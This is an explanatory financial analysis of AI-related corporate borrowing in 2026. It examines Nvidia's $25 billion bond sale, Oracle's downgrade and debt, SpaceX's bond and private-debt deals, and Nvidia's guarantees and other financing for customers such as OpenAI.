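Without the bond sale, and with everything else unchanged, Nvidia's reserve would have dropped by $18.6 billion, to $31.7 billion. Nvidia had spent almost exactly what it took in over the year before the sale, but in the July quarter it spent far more than it took in, and the bonds covered the difference.

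Nvidia's free cash flow fell by more than half, from $48.6 billion to $21.3 billion, in a quarter when its operating profit rose from $53.5 billion to $63.7 billion. Two federal tax payments caused part of the drop, but the larger cause was that customers owed Nvidia $22.4 billion more at the end of the quarter than at the start. Nvidia had given certain investment-grade customers longer to pay for large orders, in some cases up to a year.

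Nvidia also moved from corporate debt to US Treasury securities. In January it had $15.5 billion of other companies' debt among its securities and cash equivalents, and by July it had none, while its Treasury holdings rose from $21.7 billion to $45.3 billion. Of the debt securities it held in July, $41.0 billion matured within a year, up from $24.3 billion in April. A company that planned to keep its cash for years would usually accept a little more risk or a longer maturity for a better yield. Nvidia's choices suggest that it expected to need the money soon, though simple caution would also explain them.

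Nvidia's shares in listed companies would not have been much help. They were worth $47.7 billion in July, but agreements not to sell covered all but about $6 billion of that. Nvidia counts $42.8 billion of the shares as a further source of liquidity, which excludes $5.0 billion that it couldn't sell until as late as December 2027.

Nvidia could therefore plausibly have sold the bonds to keep its cash reserve from falling, though it didn't add a large amount to the reserve.

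### Locking in long-term rates

By selling fixed-rate bonds, Nvidia protected itself against having to borrow later at higher rates. So far this has worked out well. Fixed-rate bonds lose value when market rates rise, and Nvidia's have lost about $1 billion. The old notes were worth $7.4 billion in April, and investors paid just under $25 billion for the new ones in June, for a total of about $32.4 billion. On 26 July, Nvidia estimated that all its bonds were worth $31.4 billion.

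A fall of $1 billion, or 3%, in bonds with this mix of maturities suggests that yields had risen by about 0.4 percentage points. This is a rough estimate, because the old notes may have lost some of their value before the sale. Borrowing $25 billion at the higher yields would have cost Nvidia about $100 million more a year. Nvidia kept paying the June rates, and its lenders bore the loss.

The terms suggest that this wasn't Nvidia's main reason for selling the bonds, and a good result doesn't show that it was a reason at all. Nvidia borrowed only $6.5 billion for twenty or thirty years. It borrowed $7 billion for two or three years, which gives little protection from a long rise in rates. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had all sold bonds of forty years or more in the months before. The make-whole provision also means Nvidia gains little if rates fall.

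### Buying back shares

Buybacks are a plausible reason for the borrowing, given its timing. Nvidia sold the bonds four weeks after its board increased the buyback authorization and raised the dividend. In the July quarter, it paid shareholders $25.7 billion through buybacks and dividends, about as much as it had borrowed and $4.4 billion more than its free cash flow.

In September the board added $150 billion to the repurchase authorisation. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter. About $22 billion of that must have gone on buybacks, because the unused authorisation was $99.3 billion in July and $227.3 billion in October, after the addition. The other $6 billion or so went on dividends. At $22 billion a quarter, the remaining authorisation would last more than two and a half years.

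Buybacks hardly changed after the sale, which weakens this explanation. Nvidia spent $19.3 billion on them in the quarter before the sale, with no new debt, then $19.7 billion and about $22 billion in the next two quarters. The bonds would have paid for little more than one quarter of buybacks at that pace. They may have allowed Nvidia to maintain that pace when its free cash flow fell in the summer. But if Nvidia had borrowed to buy back many more shares, buybacks should have jumped in the July and October quarters.

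The higher dividend cost Nvidia an extra $5.8 billion a quarter, but its profits covered that many times over. In the October quarter, it made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion.

### Stakes in AI companies

Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on stakes in other companies in the first half of fiscal 2027, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier and far more than the bonds raised. As of July, it had conditionally committed to invest another $25 billion in AI model developers, infrastructure funds and other private companies. It expected to pay $18 billion of this by January 2027.

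However, most of Nvidia's first-half spending on such stakes came before the bond sale. Its cash spending on them fell from $26.6 billion in the April quarter to about $15.8 billion in the July quarter, when it also sold shares for roughly $7 billion.

Nvidia has since agreed to acquire Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's November filing. Cash on hand is useful for deals like this, and bonds are a better way to raise it than short-term commercial paper because a stake in a private company may take years to sell.

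The investments had also done well so far, with gains of $23.7 billion in the first half, mostly unrealised. But Nvidia has to pay interest on the bonds however the investments perform, so those gains don't show that borrowing at 3.88% to invest was cheap. Many of the investments are in companies that buy Nvidia's chips, so a slump in AI spending would hurt both its sales and its investments.

### Paying suppliers before customers pay

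Nvidia's supply commitments grew faster than anything else in its accounts, from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

The July increase was mainly for memory chips and manufacturing facilities. Nvidia expected to pay $92 billion of the $279 billion by the end of January 2027, $87 billion in the next financial year and $88 billion in the year after that.

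The $25 billion from the bonds is small beside such sums, and Nvidia will normally pay its suppliers out of sales. But it needs money to cover the wait between paying suppliers and being paid by customers. It has to buy memory, have the chips made (mostly by other companies) and ship the systems, and it then gives some customers up to a year to pay. The longer the wait and the larger the orders, the more cash Nvidia has to put up.

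In the first half of the year this took a lot of cash:

- Customers' unpaid bills grew by $24.6 billion.
- Inventories grew by $10.2 billion, and the raw materials among them tripled, from $3.8 billion to $11.3 billion.
- Prepayments and other assets took another $6.5 billion.
- Nvidia got about $14 billion of this back by owing more to its suppliers, the tax authorities and others.

The net effect was to tie up $27 billion, slightly more than Nvidia raised in June.

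A growing company has a lasting need to fund unpaid customer bills, even if each is paid within a year, because as one customer pays, the company sends a larger bill to the next. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027. If customers' unpaid bills stayed at the same share of quarterly revenue as in July, they would reach about $85 billion, tying up another $22 billion. Commercial paper is the usual way to cover such bills, and a thirty-year bond can look odd for the purpose, but commercial paper is a poor fit for a need that lasts for years. On 26 July Nvidia still had no commercial paper outstanding, and the seven June series were the only bonds it had added.

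Nvidia added $160 billion of supply commitments between 27 April and 26 July, but it hasn't published how much of that it had signed by 15 June. Agreements this large usually take months to negotiate, so Nvidia's finance staff very likely knew that large ones were coming when they prepared the bond sale.

Nvidia came close to giving this reason itself in its July accounts, where it wrote that it keeps reviewing "our access to external capital" to make sure it can pay for future commitments. The benchmark is relevant here too, because a company with $279 billion of supply commitments may want to be sure it can borrow quickly at a known price, even if it doesn't need the money yet.

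### Why nobody can trace the bond money

None of these tests can show which money Nvidia used for which payment. Nvidia received the $24.9 billion on 18 June, in a quarter when it collected about $74 billion from customers. Eight days later it was due to pay its first dividend at the new rate, about $6 billion. It could have paid the dividend from the bond money, customers' payments or maturing Treasury securities, and the choice would have made no difference to its shareholders, lenders or suppliers.

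Nvidia's bonds are not tied to a specific use, unlike Meta's borrowing for its data centre in Louisiana. Nvidia does not have to show in later filings which payments each bond funded.

The accounts don't show what the bond money was used for, because several items are close to $25 billion and the bonds couldn't have paid for all of them. Buybacks and dividends in the July quarter come to $25.7 billion, the cash tied up in the first half to $27 billion, and the promised investments to $25 billion.

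Without the bonds, Nvidia would have entered August with about $32 billion in reserve and $92 billion of supply payments to make by January. Strong sales would probably have let it make those payments. For a bigger margin of safety, it could have stopped buybacks for one quarter, which would have saved about $20 billion, and sold commercial paper. Judging from the accounts, Nvidia most likely borrowed so that it could take on far larger supply commitments, and give customers longer to pay, without cutting its buybacks or running down its cash. The unnamed source's benchmark explains why it sold seven evenly sized series instead of one or two.

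## Oracle, SpaceX and other AI borrowers from June to December 2026

Oracle needed outside money to pay for its expansion, whereas Nvidia could have paid its bills in 2026 without the $25 billion from its bonds. Oracle is a software company that now fills data centres with AI chips and rents them out. In the year to 31 May 2026, its business brought in $32.0 billion of cash, and its capital spending was $55.7 billion.

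### Oracle's $50 billion plan

On 1 February 2026 Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half by borrowing and half by issuing shares. It planned one bond sale early in the year and did not expect another before 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that Bank of America's analysts considered the plan for a single sale the most important part of the announcement, because they had seen uncertainty about borrowing by the big AI spenders as the main risk for 2026. Investors who bought Oracle's bonds in February did not want another sale in May to lower the price of the bonds they held.

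In March Oracle (2026) described the target as "up to $50 billion". By September it had raised that much:

| Part of the plan | Announced in February | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | About half the total, in one sale | $25 billion, in February |
| Preferred shares that later convert into ordinary shares | A modest part of the share half | $5 billion, in February |
| Ordinary shares sold gradually at market prices | Up to $20 billion | $20 billion, between June and August |
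| Total | $45 billion to $50 billion | $50 billion |

Oracle sold the ordinary shares at a bad time. Their price had fallen to around $125 by 22 July, nearly 50% lower than a year earlier, according to *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026). At $125, raising $20 billion takes 160 million new shares, or about 5.5% of the company. A year earlier, it would have taken roughly half as many.

Oracle also sets fundraising targets for its financial year, which runs from June to May, and these overlap with its calendar-year plan. In June it expected to raise about $40 billion in the year to May 2027, including the same $20 billion of ordinary shares, which left about $20 billion to raise after August. Oracle had said it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, so any borrowing towards that target would fall between January and May 2027.

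### Oracle's debt and its dependence on OpenAI

Oracle (2026) listed $129.5 billion of borrowings in its results for the year to May, up from $92.6 billion a year earlier. Interest cost it $4.6 billion, equal to 22% of its $20.6 billion operating profit. Free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, compared with minus $0.4 billion the year before.

Spending then sped up. Oracle (2026) reported $23 billion of cash from operations and free cash flow of minus $5 billion for the three months to August. That implies capital spending of about $28 billion, half as much as in the whole previous year.

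Some of Oracle's customers help pay for the hardware by buying the chips themselves or paying for them in advance. By May, these arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware in Oracle's large AI contracts.

No single customer accounted for 10% of Oracle's revenue in the year to May, according to Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, a summary of the annual report. The risk of depending on one customer is in its backlog, the future revenue that customers have contracted to pay, which was $638 billion in May and $664 billion in August. S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of the May figure, and Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, put its share of the August figure at about 45%. Both estimates come to roughly $300 billion, more than four times Oracle's revenue in the year to May.

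Only about 12% of the May backlog, or $77 billion, was due to become revenue within a year. Oracle has to build or lease the data centres well before most of the money arrives. Dubitsky, who has long argued that Oracle's ratings are too high, counts $300 billion of binding leases and equipment contracts. If OpenAI paid late or asked for less computing power, Oracle would still owe the rent. It could look for other tenants, but a slump that hurt OpenAI would probably hurt them too.

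Some bondholders have sued Oracle, accusing it of hiding this risk. In early December a judge in Manhattan refused to dismiss the case, according to *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026). The ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether the accusation is true.

### The downgrade to BBB-

On 9 July S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, with a stable outlook, as Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026) reported. Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026) listed S&P's reasons as rising capital spending, an uncertain path to profit, a fast-changing industry and reliance on a few customers.

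S&P also admitted that it had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest, according to Quirke. It now expected free cash flow of about minus $42 billion in the year to May 2027, nearly double the deficit it had forecast. Ordinary dividends at the current rate add about $6 billion, and $7 billion of debt falls due within the year, so Oracle needs $55 billion in total. If it raises $40 billion as planned, the other $15 billion has to come from the $31 billion of cash it held in May. Oracle can manage that for one year, but it would have much less room for a second year like it.

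Critics thought S&P had rated Oracle too highly. Koharki (2026) argued this in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, and Dubitsky thinks the rating is six steps too high. In July, investors were already pricing Oracle's debt as closer to junk (below investment grade), according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*.

Dubitsky puts the price of insuring Oracle's debt for five years at under 60 basis points in November 2025 and around 300 a year later. It reached a record of about 385 on 4 December 2026. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters story, also gives a yield of 8.47% on Oracle's bonds due in 2031. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%.

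If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, a CDS price of 385 basis points implies a default chance of about 6.4% a year, or 18% over three years. S&P's historical three-year default rate for companies rated B, five steps below BBB-, is 12.41%. The CDS market was therefore pricing Oracle like a company with a much worse rating.

But part of that price probably comes from hedging, because banks and funds have lent heavily to data centre projects that depend on rent from Oracle. *Apollo Muscles In on Wall Street's Turf With $300 Billion of Loans* (Benitez, 2026) lists a $38 billion loan for Oracle's data centre projects in Texas and Wisconsin.

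Little of that loan can be on Oracle's balance sheet, because two bond sales account for $43 billion of the $46 billion the company borrowed in the year to May. The sites' developers presumably owe the money and will repay it from Oracle's rent. Another loan of this kind, $18 billion for a data centre in New Mexico, had recently traded at 90 cents on the dollar, according to Dubitsky, so its lenders had good reason to want insurance.

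### SpaceX's first bonds

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, became an AI borrower in February 2026 when it acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models and owned the social network X. SpaceX's debt had risen from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025 once xAI's obligations were included, according to Pau and Weinberg in *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year*.

The credit research firm Octus found that some of the debt carried high fixed interest rates, 12.5% on xAI's loans and 9.5% on X's. SpaceX arranged a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan used until a company finds longer-term funding, to replace $17.5 billion of this debt. It then listed its shares on 12 June, raising a record $75 billion.

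A week later, SpaceX's banks were preparing a bond sale of at least $20 billion to repay the bridge loan due in September 2027, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion* (2026). All three main rating agencies put SpaceX in the BBB tier. The bonds were senior and unsecured, like Nvidia's.

SpaceX also sold $25 billion of bonds on 23 June, eight days after Nvidia's sale. The table compares the two companies' coupons at the same maturities. SpaceX's coupons are from Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering*.

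| Maturity | SpaceX amount | SpaceX coupon | Nvidia coupon | Difference (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $7.0 billion | 5.350% | 4.500% | 85 |
| 7 years | $6.0 billion | 5.650% | 4.750% | 90 |
| 10 years | $6.0 billion | 5.875% | 4.950% | 92.5 |
| 20 years | $2.5 billion | 6.600% | 5.550% | 105 |
| 30 years | $3.5 billion | 6.650% | 5.625% | 102.5 |

SpaceX's coupons add up to $1.46 billion a year. At Nvidia's coupons, the same five series would cost $231 million less.

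The spread on SpaceX's ten-year bond was 140 basis points, compared with 50 for Nvidia's. Treasury & Risk (2026) reported that SpaceX's spread was about 40 basis points above the average for BBB-rated debt. Just over half of the 90-point gap between the two companies therefore corresponds to the difference in their ratings, and the rest is extra yield that investors wanted from SpaceX in particular. Ten-year bonds from Intel, a technology company with a similar rating, traded at a spread about half a percentage point lower than SpaceX's, according to Quartz (2026).

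Lenders probably worried most about how much cash SpaceX would use. It held more than $100 billion on 19 June, about twice Nvidia's reserve in April, but S&P expected it to spend more than it brought in through 2030, with the gap growing sharply in 2027. Grant Nachman of the fund manager Shorecliff also said that "the equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't", so lenders gain nothing if SpaceX's more ambitious plans, such as data centres in space, succeed.

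Orders for SpaceX's bonds peaked at almost $90 billion, slightly above Nvidia's reported $85 billion, and fell to $73 billion by the time the banks set the price. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX's Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026) reported that the banks cut the spread on the ten-year bond by about 25 basis points during the sale. Nvidia's banks made the same cut on its thirty-year bond.

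The sale still cut Musk's companies' yearly interest bill from $1.8 billion to $1.5 billion, although they owed more, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*. The $1.5 billion matches the coupons on the new bonds alone, so it probably leaves out SpaceX's other debts, such as its chip leases.

By the end of 25 June, two days after the sale, the bonds had lost about $305 million relative to Treasuries, or 1.2% of the amount sold, according to Alliance News' *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* (2026). That loss implies that spreads had widened by around 17 basis points on average. The banks had cut the spread further than investors were happy with.

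### SpaceX's $40 billion of private debt

In October SpaceX sought to borrow $40 billion more, this time mostly from private lenders, to pay for more chips and data centres. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* that the investment firm Apollo and Goldman Sachs were leading the deal. People familiar with it expected a rate of about 8.3% on the lowest-rated part and about 7.75% on a safer part secured by some of SpaceX's chips.

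Four days later, *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (Hoffman, 2026) put the interest rate on the most expensive part of the debt at up to 8.75%. The highest coupon in June had been 6.65%, and the headline attributes the difference of about two percentage points to fears about AI.

Most of that difference may have another cause. In February a company managed by Valor Equity Partners borrowed to buy chips for SpaceX, and a description of the loan by the fund manager State Street makes a better comparison. The arrangement works like this:

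1. Valor's company buys $5.4 billion of chips, using $3.5 billion of debt arranged by Apollo and $1.9 billion of investors' own money.
2. It leases the chips to SpaceX for five years, and SpaceX also pays for upkeep, insurance and taxes.
3. The rent repays the lenders by February 2031, and SpaceX guarantees the lease.

The debt has an investment-grade rating and pays 7.375%. SpaceX's ordinary bonds due four months later, in June 2031, pay 5.35%. Lenders were already getting about two percentage points more on private, chip-backed debt than on SpaceX's public bonds before any reports of an October panic. Private debt is harder to sell, and AI chips lose value quickly.

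The chip-backed part of the October deal cost only about 0.4 percentage points more than the February loan, and a general rise in interest rates could explain some or all of that. But SpaceX had raised $75 billion from its share sale and obtained three public credit ratings since February, so lenders might have been expected to charge it less. The fear premium was probably real but well below two percentage points.

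At an average rate of 8%, the new debt would cost SpaceX $3.2 billion a year, more than twice the interest on its June bonds.

### Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX compared

| | Nvidia | Oracle | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P rating in mid-July 2026 | AA | BBB- | BBB tier |
| Debt | $33.5 billion of bonds | $129.5 billion in May | $25 billion of bonds, plus leases and other debt |
| Yearly interest | $1.45 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.46 billion on the June bonds |
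| Interest as a share of operating profit | 0.7% | 22% | – |
| Free cash flow | +$119.0 billion, year to April | −$23.7 billion, year to May | Negative through 2030, on S&P's forecast |
| Spread on ten-year bond sold in June 2026 | 50 basis points | – | 140 basis points |
| Yield on bonds due in 2031 | 4.54% in June | 8.47% in December | About 5.35% in June |

The calculation of Nvidia's interest as a share of operating profit uses four times its April-quarter profit. SpaceX was spending more than its business brought in, so comparing its interest with its cash is more useful. A year's interest on the June bonds was less than 1.5% of the cash it held that month, so it was in no danger of missing a payment soon.

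Oracle planned no bond sale after February, so the table has no new ten-year spread for it. The yields in the last row come from different months, and market rates rose by perhaps 0.4 percentage points between Nvidia's sale and late July alone. A rise of that size explains only a small part of the gap between Oracle and the other two.

Lenders seem to have cared most about whether a company could repay them from money its business was already earning, as Nvidia could. SpaceX had a large cash reserve to draw on while it waited for its spending to pay off. Oracle had a smaller reserve, five times as much debt as SpaceX had in bonds, and a backlog that relied on one customer. The ranking does not follow cash holdings, since SpaceX had the most cash and paid far more to borrow than Nvidia. It does not follow ratings closely either, since Oracle and SpaceX were at most two steps apart and Oracle's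 debt yielded about three percentage points more by December.

### Whether lenders began to ask for more

The large cloud companies kept borrowing after June. The table sets Amazon's July sale beside SpaceX's two deals.

| Date | Borrower | Amount | Price | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | SpaceX | $25 billion of bonds | Spread of 140 basis points on the ten-year bond | Almost $90 billion at peak, $73 billion at the end |
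| July | Amazon | $25 billion of bonds | 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on the longest bonds | About $62 billion |
| October | SpaceX | $40 billion, mostly private debt | About 7.75% on the chip-backed part, up to 8.75% on the most expensive part | – |

These bond sales drew fewer orders for their size than usual. Final orders were 2.9 times the amount on offer for SpaceX and 2.5 times for Amazon, while the average for investment-grade sales in 2026 was about four times, according to Bloomberg data that Treasury & Risk cited in June. Nvidia's orders peaked at 3.4 times, also below the average. Size explains part of the gap, because a company selling $1 billion of bonds needs only $4 billion of orders to reach the average, while Nvidia would have needed $100 billion.

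Prices after the sales are better evidence than order books. Nvidia's new bonds were also trading slightly weaker relative to Treasuries a week after the sale, though ordinary market movements might explain such a small decline. SpaceX's bonds weakened much more. DiMauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that by mid-October investors were also buying default insurance on the most indebted companies that rent out AI computing power, including Oracle and CoreWeave.

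Lenders demanded higher returns, mostly from borrowers whose spending exceeded their income, but they kept lending. SpaceX raised $5 billion more than it had first sought in June, and Amazon raised its $25 billion despite having already borrowed heavily that year. Higher borrowing costs did not force either company to postpone its sale.

Smaller companies, including bitcoin miners and other data centre developers such as TeraWulf, Cipher Mining and Applied Digital, followed Meta in selling bonds privately to large investors, according to The Information. In Meta's Louisiana deal, the fund manager PIMCO had bought about $18 billion of the $27 billion on offer and divided the bonds among its own funds and other partners. A market that depends so heavily on a few very large buyers can close quickly if one of them decides it owns enough.

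### AI borrowers in bond indexes

Many people lend to AI companies without choosing to, through funds that track a bond index, a list of bonds that represents a whole market. Most of these indexes weight each company in proportion to its debt. When a company borrows more, its weight rises, and the funds have to buy more of its bonds, whether or not its finances have improved.

Outlook Business estimates the US investment-grade market at $8 trillion. The next table compares that with the debt in six AI borrowers' accounts and their recent dollar bond sales.

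| Borrower | Debt counted | Share of $8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $129.5 billion, all borrowings in May 2026 | 1.6% |
| Meta | $84 billion, long-term debt at the end of 2025 plus the April sale | 1.0% |
| Amazon | $77 billion, dollar bonds sold from November 2025 to July 2026 | 1.0% |
| Alphabet | $37.5 billion, dollar bonds sold in November 2025 and February 2026 | 0.5% |
| Nvidia | $33.5 billion, all bonds | 0.4% |
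| SpaceX | $25 billion, June bonds | 0.3% |
| Total | $386 billion | 4.8% |

This is a rough estimate of their weight, not an index provider's figure. It leaves out Microsoft and the older bonds of Amazon and Alphabet, which would raise the total. It also includes some Oracle loans that no bond index would count. Index providers differ on whether to include bonds like SpaceX's, which it sold only to large investors without registering them with the regulator.

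AI borrowers' share of existing debt is likely to keep rising. By Vanguard's count, the four large cloud companies and Oracle sold about 11% of new investment-grade bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the share of existing debt in this estimate, even though the estimate also includes Nvidia and SpaceX.

The weight could fall abruptly if Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, because its bonds would drop out of these indexes and the funds that track them would have to sell. Most index providers combine the ratings of several agencies, so one more cut by S&P might not be enough to remove Oracle's bonds. Dubitsky has warned since December 2025 that Oracle could become the largest company ever to fall from investment grade to junk. Holders who expect forced selling have a reason to sell first, which may partly explain why Oracle's bonds already yield so much.

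## Nvidia's financing of its customers and the price of insuring its debt, July to October 2026

Insuring Nvidia's debt cost about twice as much in late July 2026 as in June, although it had sold no more bonds and its operating profit was still rising. Investors were reacting largely to reports that Nvidia might back hundreds of billions of dollars of its customers' spending. Many AI companies can't borrow enough on their own to build the data centres they want. Nvidia therefore invests in some of them, guarantees their rent or promises to rent computing capacity from them, and they spend much of their money on its chips. Critics call this circular financing.

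### How Nvidia supports its customers

The simplest way for Nvidia to finance a customer is to buy its shares. On its earnings call of 26 August, Nvidia (2026) put its investments in the leading AI developers at nearly $50 billion. Nvidia profits as both a shareholder and a supplier if a developer does well, but it can lose everything it invested if the developer fails.

Nvidia gives some customers credit by allowing them more time to pay, though it denies lending to the companies that rent out its chips. "We're not making loans," its finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the call. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45. At that quarter's sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of credit. Nvidia offered the longer terms only to investment-grade customers, so this credit is probably the safest support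 it gives.

A guarantee is a promise to pay if the customer doesn't. Nvidia pays no cash upfront, and a data centre's owner and lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit instead of the tenant's.

An AI cloud, a company that buys chips and rents out their computing power, often needs a long-term tenant before lenders will finance its data centre. In a rent-back deal, Nvidia agrees to pay for part of the capacity, usually for six years, if nobody else rents it. When other tenants rent it, Nvidia's obligation shrinks, and it may get a share of their rent.

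Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI cloud buys $10 billion of Nvidia's systems and Nvidia promises to rent $1 billion of capacity a year for six years. At the July quarter's gross margin of 75%, Nvidia makes $7.5 billion on the sale before its research and other running costs. If other tenants take all the capacity, Nvidia keeps the $7.5 billion. If none do, it pays the cloud $6 billion in rent and keeps $1.5 billion, plus computing capacity that it may not need. The deal still makes a small profit, but the $10 billion of revenue would have greatly overstated demand.

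Nvidia has also signed data centre leases that it expects to hand over to other companies, and it must pay the rent on any it can't hand over. The table shows the main kinds of support in Nvidia's accounts for 26 July, together with a guarantee it signed in August.

| Support | Amount | What Nvidia could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes in other companies and funds | $99 billion | The value of the stakes |
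| Promised investments | $25 billion | Money it has yet to pay in |
| Promises to rent capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion | The cost of capacity nobody else rents |
| Leases it expects to hand over | $20 billion | The rent, if nobody takes over the leases |
| Guarantees of AI clouds' leases | $3.5 billion | Rent that the clouds fail to pay |
| Guarantee for OpenAI's site in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Part of OpenAI's rent and power payments |
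| Total | $288.5 billion | |

The total is an upper limit on Nvidia's exposure to its customers, and it is too high because it includes stakes in companies that aren't customers. Nvidia had promised up to $189.5 billion, not counting the stakes it already held.

Nearly half of the $581 billion total that Tunguz gives is supply commitments, which don't finance customers but could also cause large losses if demand fell.

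### The Ohio data centre, step by step

The largest item in the table is for a site in Pike County, Ohio. The developer is SB Energy, part of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. The arrangement works like this:

1. SB Energy builds data centres in nine phases, with enough power for 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment.
2. An affiliate of OpenAI rents them for 20 years, and its parent company guarantees its obligations.
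3. Nvidia guarantees part of the rent and power payments, up to $105 billion in total. SB Energy made this a condition of signing the lease.
4. In return, the site uses only Nvidia's computing systems for 20 years, with limited exceptions.
5. OpenAI pays rent to SB Energy, and Nvidia sells the systems that fill the buildings.

Nvidia expects revenue of about $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin, the generation of systems it began shipping in August. Filling 4.25 gigawatts at that rate would bring in $170 billion. At the 72% to 73% gross margin Nvidia forecasts for its next financial year, it would make roughly $120 billion before running costs, and later upgrades would bring more.

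The guarantee doesn't pay for any of those systems. It covers the site, and somebody still has to finance the chips.

Nvidia pays nothing for now. Each phase has its own guarantee, which generally takes effect when the lease on that phase begins. The first should begin in fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. Each guarantee then shrinks over the 20 years of its lease. Because the early ones will already be shrinking when the last phase opens, Nvidia's exposure will probably never reach the full $105 billion. The guarantees also end if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating, but Nvidia blacked out the required rating in the published contract.

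### What Nvidia would lose if OpenAI failed

If OpenAI misses a payment, SB Energy has to tell Nvidia, which may pay on OpenAI's behalf, but the missed payment alone doesn't oblige it to. The guarantee is triggered if OpenAI becomes insolvent, or if the payment is still missing after the time allowed and SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to do so.

Nvidia can then choose among several responses:

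- take over the lease, or name another company to do so
- have SB Energy look for a new tenant
- have SB Energy put the property up for sale
- let the lease end
- postpone the choice for up to a year while covering certain costs

The formula for Nvidia's final payment is also blacked out. The contract's title, a "residual value guaranty", and its definitions suggest that Nvidia covers the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what the property brings in. If the guaranteed value were $90 billion and the site sold for $60 billion, Nvidia would pay about $30 billion. If the site brought in nothing, Nvidia would pay the full $90 billion, about 2.7 times the $33.5 billion it owes on all its bonds.

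SB Energy would also have to pursue OpenAI's parent and claim on the tenant's insurance, and any money it recovered would reduce the amount Nvidia owed. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but Nvidia might recover little if OpenAI went bankrupt.

The expected loss is much smaller than the worst case. Suppose OpenAI were as likely to default as a B-rated company, about 4.3% a year based on S&P's three-year figures, and a default cost Nvidia 40% of the guaranteed amount. On the full $105 billion, the average loss would be about $1.8 billion a year. Nvidia made that much operating profit in less than three days in the July quarter.

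An average is a poor guide, though, because Nvidia's losses would probably come at the same time. OpenAI would be most likely to fail when demand for AI computing was weak, and a replacement tenant would be hardest to find then. In the same slump, Nvidia's stakes in AI companies would fall in value, AI clouds would make it rent their empty capacity, and its chip sales would drop.

### The deals of July 2026

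By late July Nvidia was working on AI deals potentially worth more than $750 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026). The total combines a partnership worth more than $500 billion with SK Group, the South Korean parent of the memory chip maker SK hynix, and a guarantee of up to $250 billion that Nvidia was still negotiating for OpenAI's Ohio site.

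The $750 billion doesn't include a third possible deal. *英伟达五年期CDS创纪录狂飙，AI循环融资担忧彻底引爆？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, cited people familiar with the talks as saying Nvidia was also discussing financing for a $350 billion project to buy its chips for OpenAI.

Nvidia (2026) announced the SK partnership on 24 July, when the companies had signed only letters of intent. SK Telecom, another part of the group, would build data centres with up to 2 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, and SK hynix would supply Nvidia with memory for years. The announcement mentions no investment, loan or guarantee by Nvidia.

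It doesn't break down the $500 billion either, as Converge Digest's *SK Group and NVIDIA Outline $500B-Plus AI Initiative* pointed out. A rough split is possible because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the full cost of a gigawatt of data centre at about $60 billion on the August call. At that rate, two gigawatts would cost around $120 billion, and most of the other $380 billion or more would have to be memory, which Nvidia buys from SK. The largest part of the headline figure would therefore be Nvidia's own purchases rather than customer financing.

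Most of that $380 billion can't have been a firm order in July, because Nvidia's supply commitments to all its suppliers came to $279 billion two days after the announcement.

The next table compares the headline totals with what Nvidia had committed by the end of August. It includes an August plan to raise money for data centres through six investment firms, among them Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs.

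| Deal | Headline total | Nvidia's own money or guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| SK Group | More than $500 billion | None announced |
| OpenAI's Ohio site | Up to $250 billion | Guarantee of up to $105 billion |
| Chip purchases for OpenAI | $350 billion | No deal in Nvidia's August filing |
| Plan with six investment firms | More than $500 billion | Optional support for some projects |

The Ohio guarantee shrank because the project became smaller. The July talks were about $250 billion for a 10-gigawatt site, or $25 billion per gigawatt. The signed deal covers 4.25 gigawatts at $24.7 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts, which would add about $94 billion at the same rate.

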